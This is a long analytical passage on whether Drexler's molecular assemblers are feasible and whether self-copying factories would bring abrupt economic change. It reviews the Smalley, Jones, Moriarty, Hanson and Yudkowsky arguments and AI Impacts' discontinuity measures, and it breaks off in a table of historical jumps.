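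In his fat fingers objection, Smalley wrote that five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together during an ordinary reaction, in a region no more than a nanometre across. He thought that controlling the reaction completely would take a manipulator for each atom, and that there wouldn't be room for them all because manipulators are made of atoms too.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule, and the atoms in it would stay in place because they are bonded to each other. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, by attaching a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. Smalley answered that a whole molecule has more atoms to control and would need even more fingers.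 But chemists don't hold any atoms in place when they run a reaction in a flask, and many such reactions still reliably give one main product. The fat fingers objection rules out a machine that steers every atom separately, which the designs in *Nanosystems* don't require.

Smalley had some excuse for the misunderstanding. *Engines of Creation* said that assemblers would "let us place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement", which sounds as if they would handle atoms one by one. Drexler later told GiveWell that the phrase "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularisation.

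The sticky fingers objection is that a tool has to bond to the piece it carries, and may not release it in the right place. Freitas and Merkle reply that some reactions may fail this way, but not all of them have to. Their main example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, then releases the protein.

The ribosome shows that stickiness is not a universal obstacle, but it doesn't show that a tool could release carbon onto a diamond surface. In 2004 a group that included Freitas and Merkle published simulations of a tool that presses a pair of carbon atoms onto diamond and pulls away. It works only if the pair's bonds to the tool break before its bonds to the diamond. A tool with germanium atoms at its end left the pair behind in about one in five attempts, and a version with silicon never did. A commenter on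 *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones, said this work took more than five years of computer time. In later, more detailed simulations by the same group, the germanium tool succeeded every time. So Smalley's worry was reasonable for at least the silicon tool, and the two sets of simulations disagreed about the germanium tool.

The argument about enzymes began because Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", don't need fingers. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could never make anything unstable in water. He argued that it couldn't make silicon crystals, steel or titanium, and that without such materials it couldn't make a radio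 or a laser.

Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. He had mentioned enzymes only as an example of molecules that guide reactions without fingers. Mechanosynthesis, which he also calls machine-phase chemistry, would not need a liquid. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site would perform some of the liquid's usual functions, and most unwanted reactions would not happen because the molecules would never meet. He regarded damage and errors as engineering problems, with solutions such as spare parts.

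Smalley's claim that enzymes need water was too strong. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov at MIT showed that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. But this doesn't help Drexler's case much, since a nearly dry enzyme is still very different from a diamond arm in a vacuum.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He granted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had written that if a reaction gave the wrong product, one could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler expected a long list, because chemists can already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and controlling position would only add to what they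 can do.

By then Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about how many reactions work, which a laboratory can investigate. Neither offered a number. Smalley closed by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which is a plain fallacy. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", although few chemists had examined it closely.

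Anyone who calls assemblers impossible has to rule out every design. Freitas and Merkle compare this task with the halting problem, where mathematicians proved that no program can determine for every program whether it will halt. Smalley had no such proof when he said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". But the lack of a proof doesn't provide a workable design. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list on the same website as their book, begins with the acknowledgment that "a great many technical challenges" stand in the way of demonstrating feasibility.

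### Jones and Moriarty on the missing steps

Richard Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, accepted more of Drexler's case than Smalley did. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a summary of his position, he agrees that people will be able to make working machines from single molecules, because cells are full of them. He disagrees with Drexler about which machines cells are evidence for. According to *NanoDebate* (2005), the record of a debate, biology is an existence proof for radical nanotechnology but not necessarily for Drexler's version of it. The machines in a cell are made of floppy materials and surrounded by random thermal motion that dominates their environment, whereas Drexler's would be stiff and would work in spite of thermal motion.

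This is a sound objection to using the ribosome as proof that a diamond factory is possible, but an argument that one is impossible would need to identify a specific physical problem. *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one candidate. In a very small diamond sphere, the outer layer or two of carbon atoms rearrange themselves into graphite, so tiny diamond parts might not keep their shape. One reply gives the example of adamantane, a molecule with ten carbon atoms arranged as they are in diamond. It has hydrogen on all its outer bonds and is stable enough to melt at 270 °C and crystallise again. This shows that finished parts can be stable, at least when hydrogen covers them. An unfinished part is a harder case, because it needs some bare bonds where the next piece can attach.

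In 2004, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose work involved moving single molecules, sent Phoenix an eight-page letter examining Freitas's plan for making the first diamond-building tool. The tool is a single molecule, so it needs a handle large enough for a microscope to hold. Freitas proposed making the handle by growing a diamond crystal on the molecule in the shape of an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty pointed out that experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules but had not reported growing that shape. Freitas's second plan was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let the two bond at random. He called the result an inferior tool because nobody could control the position or number of molecules on it.

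Moriarty compared the basic reactions to a computer's machine language. He thought *Nanosystems* gave detailed drawings of gears and bearings but passed over these elementary steps, on which everything else depended. When he asked Drexler about one reaction in the book, Drexler answered that it was not fundamental and that another reaction would do. A commenter defended Drexler by saying Moriarty was demanding a working demonstration of something still too far off. Moriarty replied that *Nanosystems* itself suggests a microscope-based version as a possible first stage, and that he would try the experiment himself if anyone gave him a coherent plan for the lowest-level steps.

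Jones objected to the attitude that "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Trying substitutes is a legitimate part of exploratory engineering, but when a machine needs many steps, it supports the claim that the machine is possible less than it seems to. Suppose one step has twenty candidate reactions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But if the machine needs ten such steps, the chance that every step has a working reaction is about 27 percent. The candidates also may not be independent, since a general difficulty with diamond surfaces could make all twenty fail.

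Moriarty later joined Freitas and Merkle's project, and in 2008 his group began experiments on diamond. They needed to see the individual atoms on the surface to know whether a reaction had worked, but after ten months they had only a few poor images. One problem was that when a tip lost its shape on diamond, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. They switched to silicon and managed to flip pairs of surface atoms from one position to another by pushing on them. The calculations about diamond tools had not predicted the difficulty of imaging diamond, because they were only about whether a reaction would happen.

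### What the National Research Council concluded in 2006

In 2003, the United States Congress passed a law requiring the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. That term did not fit Drexler's proposal, which was to guide molecules with machines. In self-assembly, molecules move into place without a machine to guide them. The council's committee addressed his proposal anyway, in a section on "site-specific chemistry" in its 2006 review of the national nanotechnology programme.

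According to GiveWell's description of this four-page part of the review, the committee considered Drexler's calculations and did not identify any specific technical errors in them. It wrote that many scientists foresee a distant future in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. But it found Drexler's work hard to judge, because the question of what future machines could do in principle was outside mainstream science and engineering. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that connect with the theoretical models.

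The committee therefore could not say whether the machine was feasible, partly because it asked for a prediction of what the best machine would eventually do, which exploratory engineering doesn't offer. Drexler claimed a lower bound, and one can know that a machine would do at least a certain amount without being able to make that prediction. The committee had a stronger case on error rates and reactions, because a lower bound also depends on those numbers and no laboratory had measured them. The lack of measurements also made its recommendation sensible.

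The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more dismissive in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But GiveWell found only two relevant pages in the Society's report, and they cited only the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. Neither institution checked the calculations step by step, so their reports are weak evidence either way.

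### What laboratories can do in 2026, and what that settles

In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They based this on the 45 years between the first hand-operated self-replicating device, a set of blocks from 1957, and the first automatic one, a LEGO robot from 2002. Scientists had assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas in 1970 and 1974, and adding 45 years to those dates gives 2015 and 2019. Freitas and Merkle added that the schedule depended more on funding than on technical difficulty. No assembler appeared, but we can infer little about *Nanosystems* from that failure because the estimate was not based on physics.

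As of October 2026, no laboratory has announced a machine that makes its own parts by mechanosynthesis. But experimenters have shown that a tip can make and break chosen bonds. In 2003 a group in Osaka pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back using only mechanical force. In 2008 another Osaka team wrote the letters "Si" on a layer of tin by swapping individual atoms at room temperature. They needed minutes for each atom, while the performance figures in *Nanosystems* require more than a million operations per second from each device.

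Most current work uses silicon. By 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, had made an 11-qubit quantum processor by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon. A microscope tip removes hydrogen atoms from chosen spots, and phosphorus then attaches only there, but it comes from a gas rather than from the tip. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has come closer to what Drexler described. It fixes specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and uses them as tools on the microscope tip above. By 2026 it had reported using these molecules to remove hydrogen atoms from the tip repeatedly. This reaction is one reliable entry on Smalley's list, but building something also requires reactions that add atoms and a way to restore each tool after use.

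Researchers have made more progress on the other route. In 1981 Drexler predicted that learning to design proteins would open a path to machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision. The first half of the prediction was right: biochemists can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for showing how. But nobody has yet made a protein machine that can be programmed to build a wide range of other structures by positioning their parts, let alone one that could begin building diamond.

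Different kinds of evidence have therefore settled different parts of the feasibility claim. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build precise products from instructions. The calculation of thermal jitter showed that a stiff arm could aim at a single atom at room temperature, before anyone could build such an arm. The microscope experiments show that mechanical force can put a chosen atom in a chosen place, at least on a few surfaces.

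None of this shows that a whole factory could work or copy itself. The people GiveWell interviewed generally thought that some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, but Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. Even *Theoretical Applied Science*, which defends Drexler's method, calls hopes of near-term diamond assemblers "false optimism".

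There is no complete cycle of reactions with known error rates in which a tool picks up a piece, attaches it, lets go, and is made ready for the next piece. Calculation can suggest which cycles to try, but the two simulations of the germanium tool gave success rates of 20 percent and 100 percent, and only an experiment can show which was closer.

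## Does a possible machine imply an abrupt change?

Suppose experimenters had completed the missing cycle of reactions and a molecular factory had built a second one. Drexler would have been right about feasibility, but that alone would not show whether the economy would change in a month or over a century. The most explicit argument from the machine to the pace of change starts from four premises that Clemmensen listed on 29 September 1996: (A) one molecular factory can build another, (B) people with an assembler can build such a factory, (C) they know how to build the first assembler, and (D) they will have capable design software.

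He reasoned from these premises in two steps. First, C and D lead to A and B. Second, A, B and D lead to "rapid feedback, economic meltdown, and the Singularity".

The step from C and D to A and B raises no problem, because the factories can become real if someone builds the first assembler and has software to design with. The other step is a problem because the conclusion contains the word "rapid" but no premise contains a duration. A and B are about what people can build, and D is about software that will exist at some unstated time. Someone could accept all four premises and also believe that each factory will need ten years to build the next. To exclude that, Clemmensen needed a fifth premise, perhaps that each generation of machines will produce a better one faster than firms and governments can adjust.

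Clemmensen had treated speed as the default. When Hanson asked on 22 September why the change would be that fast, Clemmensen answered "Why not?" and wrote that he could think of nothing to slow it except the economic disruption itself. That April, he had written in *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) that the first assembler would start a geometric progression that would supply as many assemblers as anyone wanted "in a very short time". But a geometric progression doesn't have to be fast, because each step multiplies the total by the same factor whether the step takes an hour or a decade.

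### Feedback at what speed?

Hanson replied that of course there are feedback mechanisms, but that they imply only "change at some speed". The simplest equation for feedback shows why. If a stock of machines *X* grows in proportion to itself, then

d*X*/d*t* = *rX*,

and *X* doubles every (ln 2)/*r*. The feedback is in the form of the equation, while the speed is in *r*, which has to come from somewhere else. The world economy already feeds on its own output in this way. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, estimates that it doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, and about every thousand years before the industrial revolution.

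To grow from one gram to a million tonnes, a stock of machines must multiply by 10¹², which takes about 40 doublings (2⁴⁰ is 1.1 × 10¹²). This would take 40 days at one doubling a day, or 20 years at two doublings a year. Both growth rates are consistent with the same premises about what can build what.

Energy narrows the range a little. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of runaway replicators that eat the biosphere, assumes that such machines would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they convert. If factories used as much, the last doubling, which adds half a million tonnes, would require the following power:

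| Doubling time | Time from 1 gram to a million tonnes | Average power during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 11 hours | 50,000 gigawatts, more than twice the world's total energy use |
| 1 day | 40 days | 580 gigawatts, more than all US power stations produce on average |
| 6 months | 20 years | 3 gigawatts, about three large nuclear reactors |

The 1,000 seconds come from a passage in *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle quote. Drexler assumes that a replicator contains a billion atoms and places a million per second. One such machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion. Drexler does try to supply *r*, which is more than Clemmensen offered, but his estimate depends on the assumption that placing atoms is the slow part of copying.

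Freitas and Merkle also compared the copying times of 126 living species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposed. Among the organisms, copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so large replicators are slow. A lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would have weighed 100 tons and taken a year to copy itself. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, which they estimate would take machines of ordinary size 2 to 20 years, too long for most investors. For machines that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, they give about two and a half days, which seems to be a slip, because 20 doublings would take only five and a half hours. However, the assembler they had designed would be at least a thousand times slower than an organism of its size, so a small machine would not necessarily copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

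Chris Phoenix argued in 2003 that a slow start would not last. In his contribution to *Social Implications of Nanotech*, he calculates that a factory less than a micrometre across would have to double about 60 times to fill a cubic metre, which would take five years at one doubling a month. He argues that nobody would wait that long. If a competitor started with a design that needed two years to reach a useful size, Phoenix could spend a year improving the design so that it needed only one, and still finish at the same time. This supports Clemmensen's missing premise better than anything on the list in 1996, but it assumes that the redesign is quick. Phoenix thought it "shouldn't take long" because the incentives would be huge, but drug companies have had huge incentives to cure Alzheimer's disease for decades and still have no cure.

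Even slow doubling can look sudden. At two doublings a year, the stock weighs only about a thousand tonnes after fifteen years, then grows to a million in the next five. People who watched only the tonnage would see almost no growth and then a rapid increase, even though a plot of the number of doublings over time would be a straight line from the beginning.

### Does an assembler speed up its own design?

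Peter McCluskey, another list member, saw no sign of a sudden change in the feedback. In a passage Clemmensen quotes, he called it silly to expect the first assemblers to be general-purpose devices that were easy to program, just as it would have been silly to expect the first computer to run Smalltalk, a programming language of the 1970s. He thought chemistry would limit which designs are stable, and people would need a lot of trial and error to learn to handle those limits.

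Clemmensen granted that the first assembler would not be very capable. But he pointed out that the first computer "was not useful in the fabrication of the second computer", whereas the first assembler would help make the second. He called this the sudden change, and expected it to make trial and error much quicker. Artym agreed, arguing that a molecular machine could try a huge number of arrangements and find almost at once which were stable. He added that even if the first arms were completely dumb, external computers would control them, so they would be programmable from the start.

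This is a better argument than "Why not?" because it identifies something that assemblers would shorten. Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit make a similar comparison in *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. Spaceflight engineers may wait years or decades to try a new idea, while programmers can test one in minutes or hours. The chapter predicts that experiments with early molecular manipulators will be reasonably fast.

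The time this saves depends on how much of a development cycle is spent making things. If fabrication takes a fraction *f* of the cycle and becomes instantaneous, the cycle runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Development doubles in speed if fabrication used to take half the time, and speeds up a thousandfold only if it used to take 99.9 percent. Hanson had listed the rest of the cycle, including imagining, designing, testing and tuning, and wrote that all of it takes "time and intelligence". Artym's instant test also leaves out the time needed to learn the result. Moriarty's group spent ten months trying to get clear images of a diamond surface, and a faster arm would not have made the images clearer.

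So the argument depends mostly on D, the premise about design software. Hanson remarked on 9 October that he wasn't sure there was much disagreement if John Clark meant only that such software would exist someday. He was right that "someday" is easy to concede, but an abrupt change requires good software to be ready at about the time the first assembler works.

### Could a factory make every part of itself?

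Premise A has its own weakness, which the computer scientist Nick Szabo had described two years earlier. In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, Szabo (1994) notes that Drexler derives short copying times from the number and speed of the robot arms' movements. He then cites Tim May's observation that designing a machine to work correctly through every operation is a different problem from counting the operations.

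A factory needs tools to make its parts, and more parts to make those tools. It can copy itself only if it can make all of these parts and tools, which Szabo calls closing all the loops. He suspects that the last 1 percent of them, which he calls "vitamins", could be the hardest to make. The equipment for making them might need new parts that the factory also can't make, so trying to close one loop could open several more.

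That last 1 percent can limit how fast the factories multiply. Suppose a factory can make 99 percent of the mass of a new factory, and outside workshops supply the other 1 percent at a fixed 10 kg a month. Then the factories can make one tonne of new factories a month, and they will still be making one tonne a month ten years later. In general, if the factories make a fraction *C* of themselves and outsiders supply *S* kilograms a month, new factories appear at a rate of at most *S*/(1 − *C*). At 90 percent, self-copying gives ten times what the outside suppliers could have built alone. Growth is exponential only while there are outside parts to spare, and linear after that. If the missing part is an ordinary computer chip, the exponential phase could last a long time, because the world already makes chips in enormous numbers.

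Szabo also thought that generality and speed probably trade off. A bacterium copies itself quickly but depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He expected very fast molecular robots that would make only one class of products and could not copy themselves.

He then gave several reasons to doubt this. Nobody had a good theory of how complex a self-copying system must be. Fast robots would have time to spare, so their owners might give up efficiency for flexibility. Software that imitates evolution might find designs too complicated for any engineer. And a self-copying chemistry arose within a few hundred million years of the Earth's cooling, which suggests either that the search was surprisingly effective or that many solutions exist.

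The last of these reasons helps Drexler less than the others, because life evolved its solution in water, with thousands of different compounds. Szabo worried mainly that stiff, diamond-like parts leave so few design choices that no arrangement of, for example, ten million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. If so, premise A is false for small diamond machines, however fast their arms are. Clemmensen's label for A, "proven in theory", was therefore too generous.

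### What would free production save?

Even unlimited factories would only make production cheaper, which would save at most 15% of total spending by Hanson's estimate, which he marked "(I think)". Making production a thousand times cheaper would save 14.985%, and making it a million times cheaper would save hardly any more, so past a certain point a better machine barely reduces the total.

Hanson later thought that the relevant share was even smaller. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he puts manufacturing at 15 percent of GDP and its physical capital at 5 percent, and argues that nanotechnology would directly cheapen only the capital. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would take complete automation, including quality control and error recovery, which he thought required far better artificial intelligence than existed in 1999. In July 2000 he changed the figures to 17 percent and 3.5 percent.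 By 2003 he put manufacturing at 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, with physical capital making up about a third of that. A share of a consumer good's cost is not the same as a share of GDP, which also includes services such as haircuts and schooling. But his argument requires only that the share be small, and it is small in every version.

Phoenix objected that the sum leaves out many other savings. A factory that needs no workers would also save their wages, and firms would save the costs of transport, warehousing and late deliveries, which they pay again at every stage of a supply chain. Suppose this raised the affected share from 15 to 40 percent. If those costs disappeared, a household could buy two thirds more with the same income, a gain that takes about 26 years at an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year. Even the original 15 percent is worth about eight years of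 growth. That would fall far short of ending trade, but it would stand out clearly in economic data if it came in one year.

New products are a bigger problem for Hanson's sum, because it weights everything by what people spend now. People spend nothing on products that don't exist, so making one possible counts as saving nothing. Someone in 1950 who calculated the value of free arithmetic this way would have counted clerks' wages and missed almost everything people later did with computers. Phoenix expected that products only molecular factories could make would take over a large part of the market very quickly. Clemmensen gave a more specific example in 2003. If molecular factories made solar collectors almost free, energy would become cheaper, and energy is part of the cost of nearly everything else.

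The 15 percent is therefore a fair answer to the claim that assemblers would abolish the economy by making today's goods for nothing. It is not an upper limit on what assemblers could do, but somebody also has to design the new products, test them and persuade people to buy them, which Hanson thought would be slow.

### How likely is it that every condition holds?

The same day Clemmensen posted his four premises, Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, tried to list the assumptions Clemmensen, Artym and Clark shared. The device they imagined would break down ordinary material into feedstock, scan any object up to the size of a house, work out how to build it, build it with few errors, and repair or replace itself. From this they seemed to infer that most people would live off their own small plot of land, using designs that were basically free.

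Hanson didn't much doubt that such a device would eventually be possible. He doubted everything between the device and the plot of land. His objections come to about seven further conditions:

- There is still enough land, air and sunlight for each person.
- Wealth is spread evenly enough for most people to afford an acre.
- Nobody strictly enforces copyright on the designs.
- Free designs are not much worse than private ones.
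- Production at home is nearly as efficient as specialised production far away.
- Landowners can protect their property cheaply.
- Most people would rather live on their own plot than in a dense city.

Hanson allowed that his opponents might have plausible arguments for each of the seven conditions, but asked how likely it was that all of them would hold. He gave no numbers, but if each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would hold is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent.

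Artym answered that the chance was colossal, because nobody had found a way to stop it. He said the acre was irrelevant, since people could tunnel under their neighbours, and that copyright was unenforceable. He admitted partway through that he was having too much fun to stay disciplined. Hanson replied that he couldn't just take Artym's word for such claims, and that the scenario's supporters should have been the ones to describe it in this detail.

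Clemmensen gave a more useful reply. He accepted that these assumptions "and more" had to hold, but removed the scanning and planning abilities because people could publish new designs instead. He also weakened the conclusion from most people living this way to anyone who wishes being able to. That makes the last condition on the list unnecessary, and the product rises from 21 to 26 percent. He still thought the dream unlikely because he expected a superintelligence to arrive first.

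The 21 percent figure assumes that the seven conditions are independent. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold can be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that design turns out to be easy. Each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding if it does and a 57.5 percent chance if it doesn't, and the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition still has an overall chance of 80 percent, but the chance that all seven hold rises to about 43 percent. Some of Hanson's conditions, however, make each other less likely. The dream needs a government, or some private substitute, that is too weak to stop people copying designs but strong enough to keep their neighbours off their land.

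Even if the product were correct, it would be limited evidence against an abrupt change. If a single company strictly enforced its copyright on every assembler, free living would fail, but the company might take over most manufacturing in a year. That outcome would count against Hanson's NanoDream but in favour of an abrupt change. Clemmensen partly recognised this when he objected that a gradual change, without any revolution, also rests on many assumptions, "at least as tenuous" as his own. He apologised for not listing them and promised to try later.

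### Hanson's five scenarios

In 2003 Hanson returned to the subject for a government workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology. This time he arranged the assumptions in order, so that each scenario adds one to the scenario before it. The published version, Hanson (2006), in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, runs from the conservative to the radical:

1. Atomic precision: manufacturers can put some atoms where they want. This may allow many new products, such as cheaper and smaller computers.
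2. General plants: factories that can make many kinds of goods displace most specialised ones. This happens only if the savings on design and retooling outweigh the efficiency of specialised plants.
3. Local production: small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing. They have to run almost without human help.
4. Over-capacity: the plants are so fast and cheap that they are usually idle, as home computers are. Most of a product's cost is then in design, marketing and regulation, as it is for music and software.
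5. Self-reproduction: a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Only the last scenario contains an obvious reason for a sudden break. Hanson writes that self-reproduction could give the first company or military power to achieve it a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how much production cost just before self-reproduction was achieved. How suddenly it appears depends on how long copying takes, how far ahead the leader is, and whether designs that exploit the lower cost are available.

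If both sides double their number of machines every *T* and the leader is ahead by a time *L*, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as many machines as the follower. With a lead of one week, the leader has 128 times as many if the doubling time is one day, and about 3 percent more if it is six months.

Hanson cared about the order of the steps because the size of the change depends on what goods cost beforehand. If ordinary desktop factories already made goods for $1 a kilogram, a self-copying factory that made them for ten cents would be an improvement, but not a great shock. If the previous method cost $1,000 a kilogram, the same machine would cut costs ten-thousandfold. In the first draft of his argument, Hanson suggested that if self-copying factories were much harder to design than ordinary ones, ordinary ones might already be common when the self-copying kind appeared.

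Phoenix called the ordinary molecular factory a strawman, arguing that the first one would be smaller than a micrometre and that making a kilogram of them one at a time with outside tools would be impossibly difficult. To be useful, they would have to multiply, so self-reproduction would come before over-capacity. Clemmensen likewise thought that self-reproduction follows from atomic precision and general plants and isn't a separate assumption. His inference fails for a plant that is general only within some range of products, and Szabo's vitamins show how a very capable plant could still be unable to reproduce itself. Phoenix's argument is stronger, at least for factories made entirely of molecular machines. But Hanson's scenario could happen if improved 3D printers, which need no molecular machinery, had already made most goods cheap. Phoenix conceded that such printers might have some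 of the same effects, but doubted that they would soften the change much.

A decade later Hanson found the same gap in Drexler's own work. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he accepted that physical law permits a full molecular manufacturing industry and praised Drexler's careful argument for this. But he found no argument that the industry would come suddenly, beyond the fact that people who already had it could do many things quickly. He pointed out that jet planes can circle the world in a short time, but that this hardly implied that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. His own guess was that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way since 1986 and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, those percentages would leave about 60 to 240 years. Hanson did not base his guess on a measured scale of progress, and he asked for more expert estimates.

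### Yudkowsky on factories that need no suppliers

In 2008 Yudkowsky made a more careful case for a break than Clemmensen or Artym had. He began with computers, which people use to design better computers. Nobody ever turned a lead in computing into control of the world, and he thought one reason was that every firm depends on others. A firm with better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and can't improve either without other firms. A molecular factory might avoid this dependence, because it could take atoms from its surroundings and build its own solar cells. Its owners could then reinvest all their gains locally, away from the global economy.

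This contradicts Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky*. Hanson thought futurists habitually overestimate how self-sufficient future systems will be, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that had to be self-sufficient. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the traders remain far ahead. His post *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008) likewise finds no general reason to expect nanotechnology to bring a boom in local production. Those who expect such a boom have to show that a factory cut off from the world's specialists would improve faster than one that buys the best parts and ideas from everyone. Yudkowsky gave a reason this might happen but did not estimate how large the effect would be.

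Yudkowsky also raised most of the objections to his own case. Self-copying comes in degrees, since a machine can make 25, 90 or 99 percent of itself. When one country has a factory that copies itself from raw dirt, others may have factories that do it from prepared feedstock, and everyone still has nuclear missiles. A week's lead in replicators also doesn't give a country a week's lead in weapons, because somebody has to design them. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by Freitas that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days. Freitas also estimates about 20 months for replicators that spread slowly enough to add only about 4 °C to global warming. But spreading replicators through the Earth is different from governing it, and Yudkowsky thought that a group with only replicators could not take over.

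He thought the ascent might be smooth mainly because design is difficult. He found *Nanosystems* properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Software is difficult to design even though programmers have complete control over every bit in a computer, and it takes millions of programmers to make those bits do anything useful.

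Yudkowsky therefore agreed with Hanson about where the bottleneck was, and he got an abrupt change only by imagining a way to remove it. In his scenario, molecular factories had become common, and several countries raced to create uploads, which are working copies of human brains running on computers. The winner led by a single day. If the uploads ran at ten thousand times human speed, that day would give them 27 years to design things. He didn't believe in this scenario, and expected somebody to use the new computers to build a dangerous AI first. But it includes the duration that Clemmensen's premises lacked. Its rapid feedback comes from copying and speeding up the designers, and the factories alone would not have produced it.

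## How is a technological discontinuity measured, and how often has one happened?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how sudden a change molecular factories would bring, but neither had a unit for suddenness. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, began collecting past cases of unusually fast technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far.

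### Years of progress at the old rate

The researchers pick a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and look up the best value achieved by each date. For each new record, they decide what the trend had been up to then, calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new value, and subtract the years that passed since the last record. In their example, something had been improving by 2 units a year when a new development took it from 600 units to 800 within five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

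They usually treat a trend as either a straight line or an exponential curve. If a measure goes from *m*₀ to *m*₁ in *t* years, the jump in years is

(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s* − *t*

for a line that rises by *s* units a year, and

ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/ln(1 + *g*) − *t*

for a curve that grows by a fraction *g* each year.

Suppose a measure stands at 100 and doubles overnight. If it had been growing by 2 percent a year, the jump equals about 35 years of earlier growth (ln 2/ln 1.02). If it had been rising by 2 units a year, the jump equals 50 years (100/2). Both trends add about 2 units a year just before the jump, so recent data might not show which one the measure was following.

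The result also depends heavily on how fast progress was before. A doubling equals about 690 years of progress on a measure that had been growing by 0.1 percent a year, but only two years on one that already doubled every two years, so the researchers wouldn't count the second case as a discontinuity. A ten-thousandfold fall in the cost of diamond would equal about 300 years of progress if the cost had been falling by 3 percent a year.

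With real data, the choice of trend can matter much more than in the example. Until 1858, ships carried every message across the Atlantic, and their record speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 14 in 1856. The first telegraph cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* equates this jump to 2,085 years of progress, assuming a straight-line trend. An exponential curve through the same two ship speeds gives about 200 years.

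*Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary by one of the project's main authors (Grace, 2020), reports that the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend for Royal Navy warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity at a definite date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and none of the navy's own ships was a discontinuity. Although the curve fit the navy's past ships, it forecast badly. It implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

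Because of this problem, a researcher also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it passed this test. A 150-year jump in a sparse, noisy series may be less likely to pass than a smaller jump in a smooth series.

### Ninety suggestions and ten large jumps

The researchers gathered about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. They never finished examining around fifty of these, often because they couldn't find good data.

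AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, although Grace's summary says 37 in one place. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve contained a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
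|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
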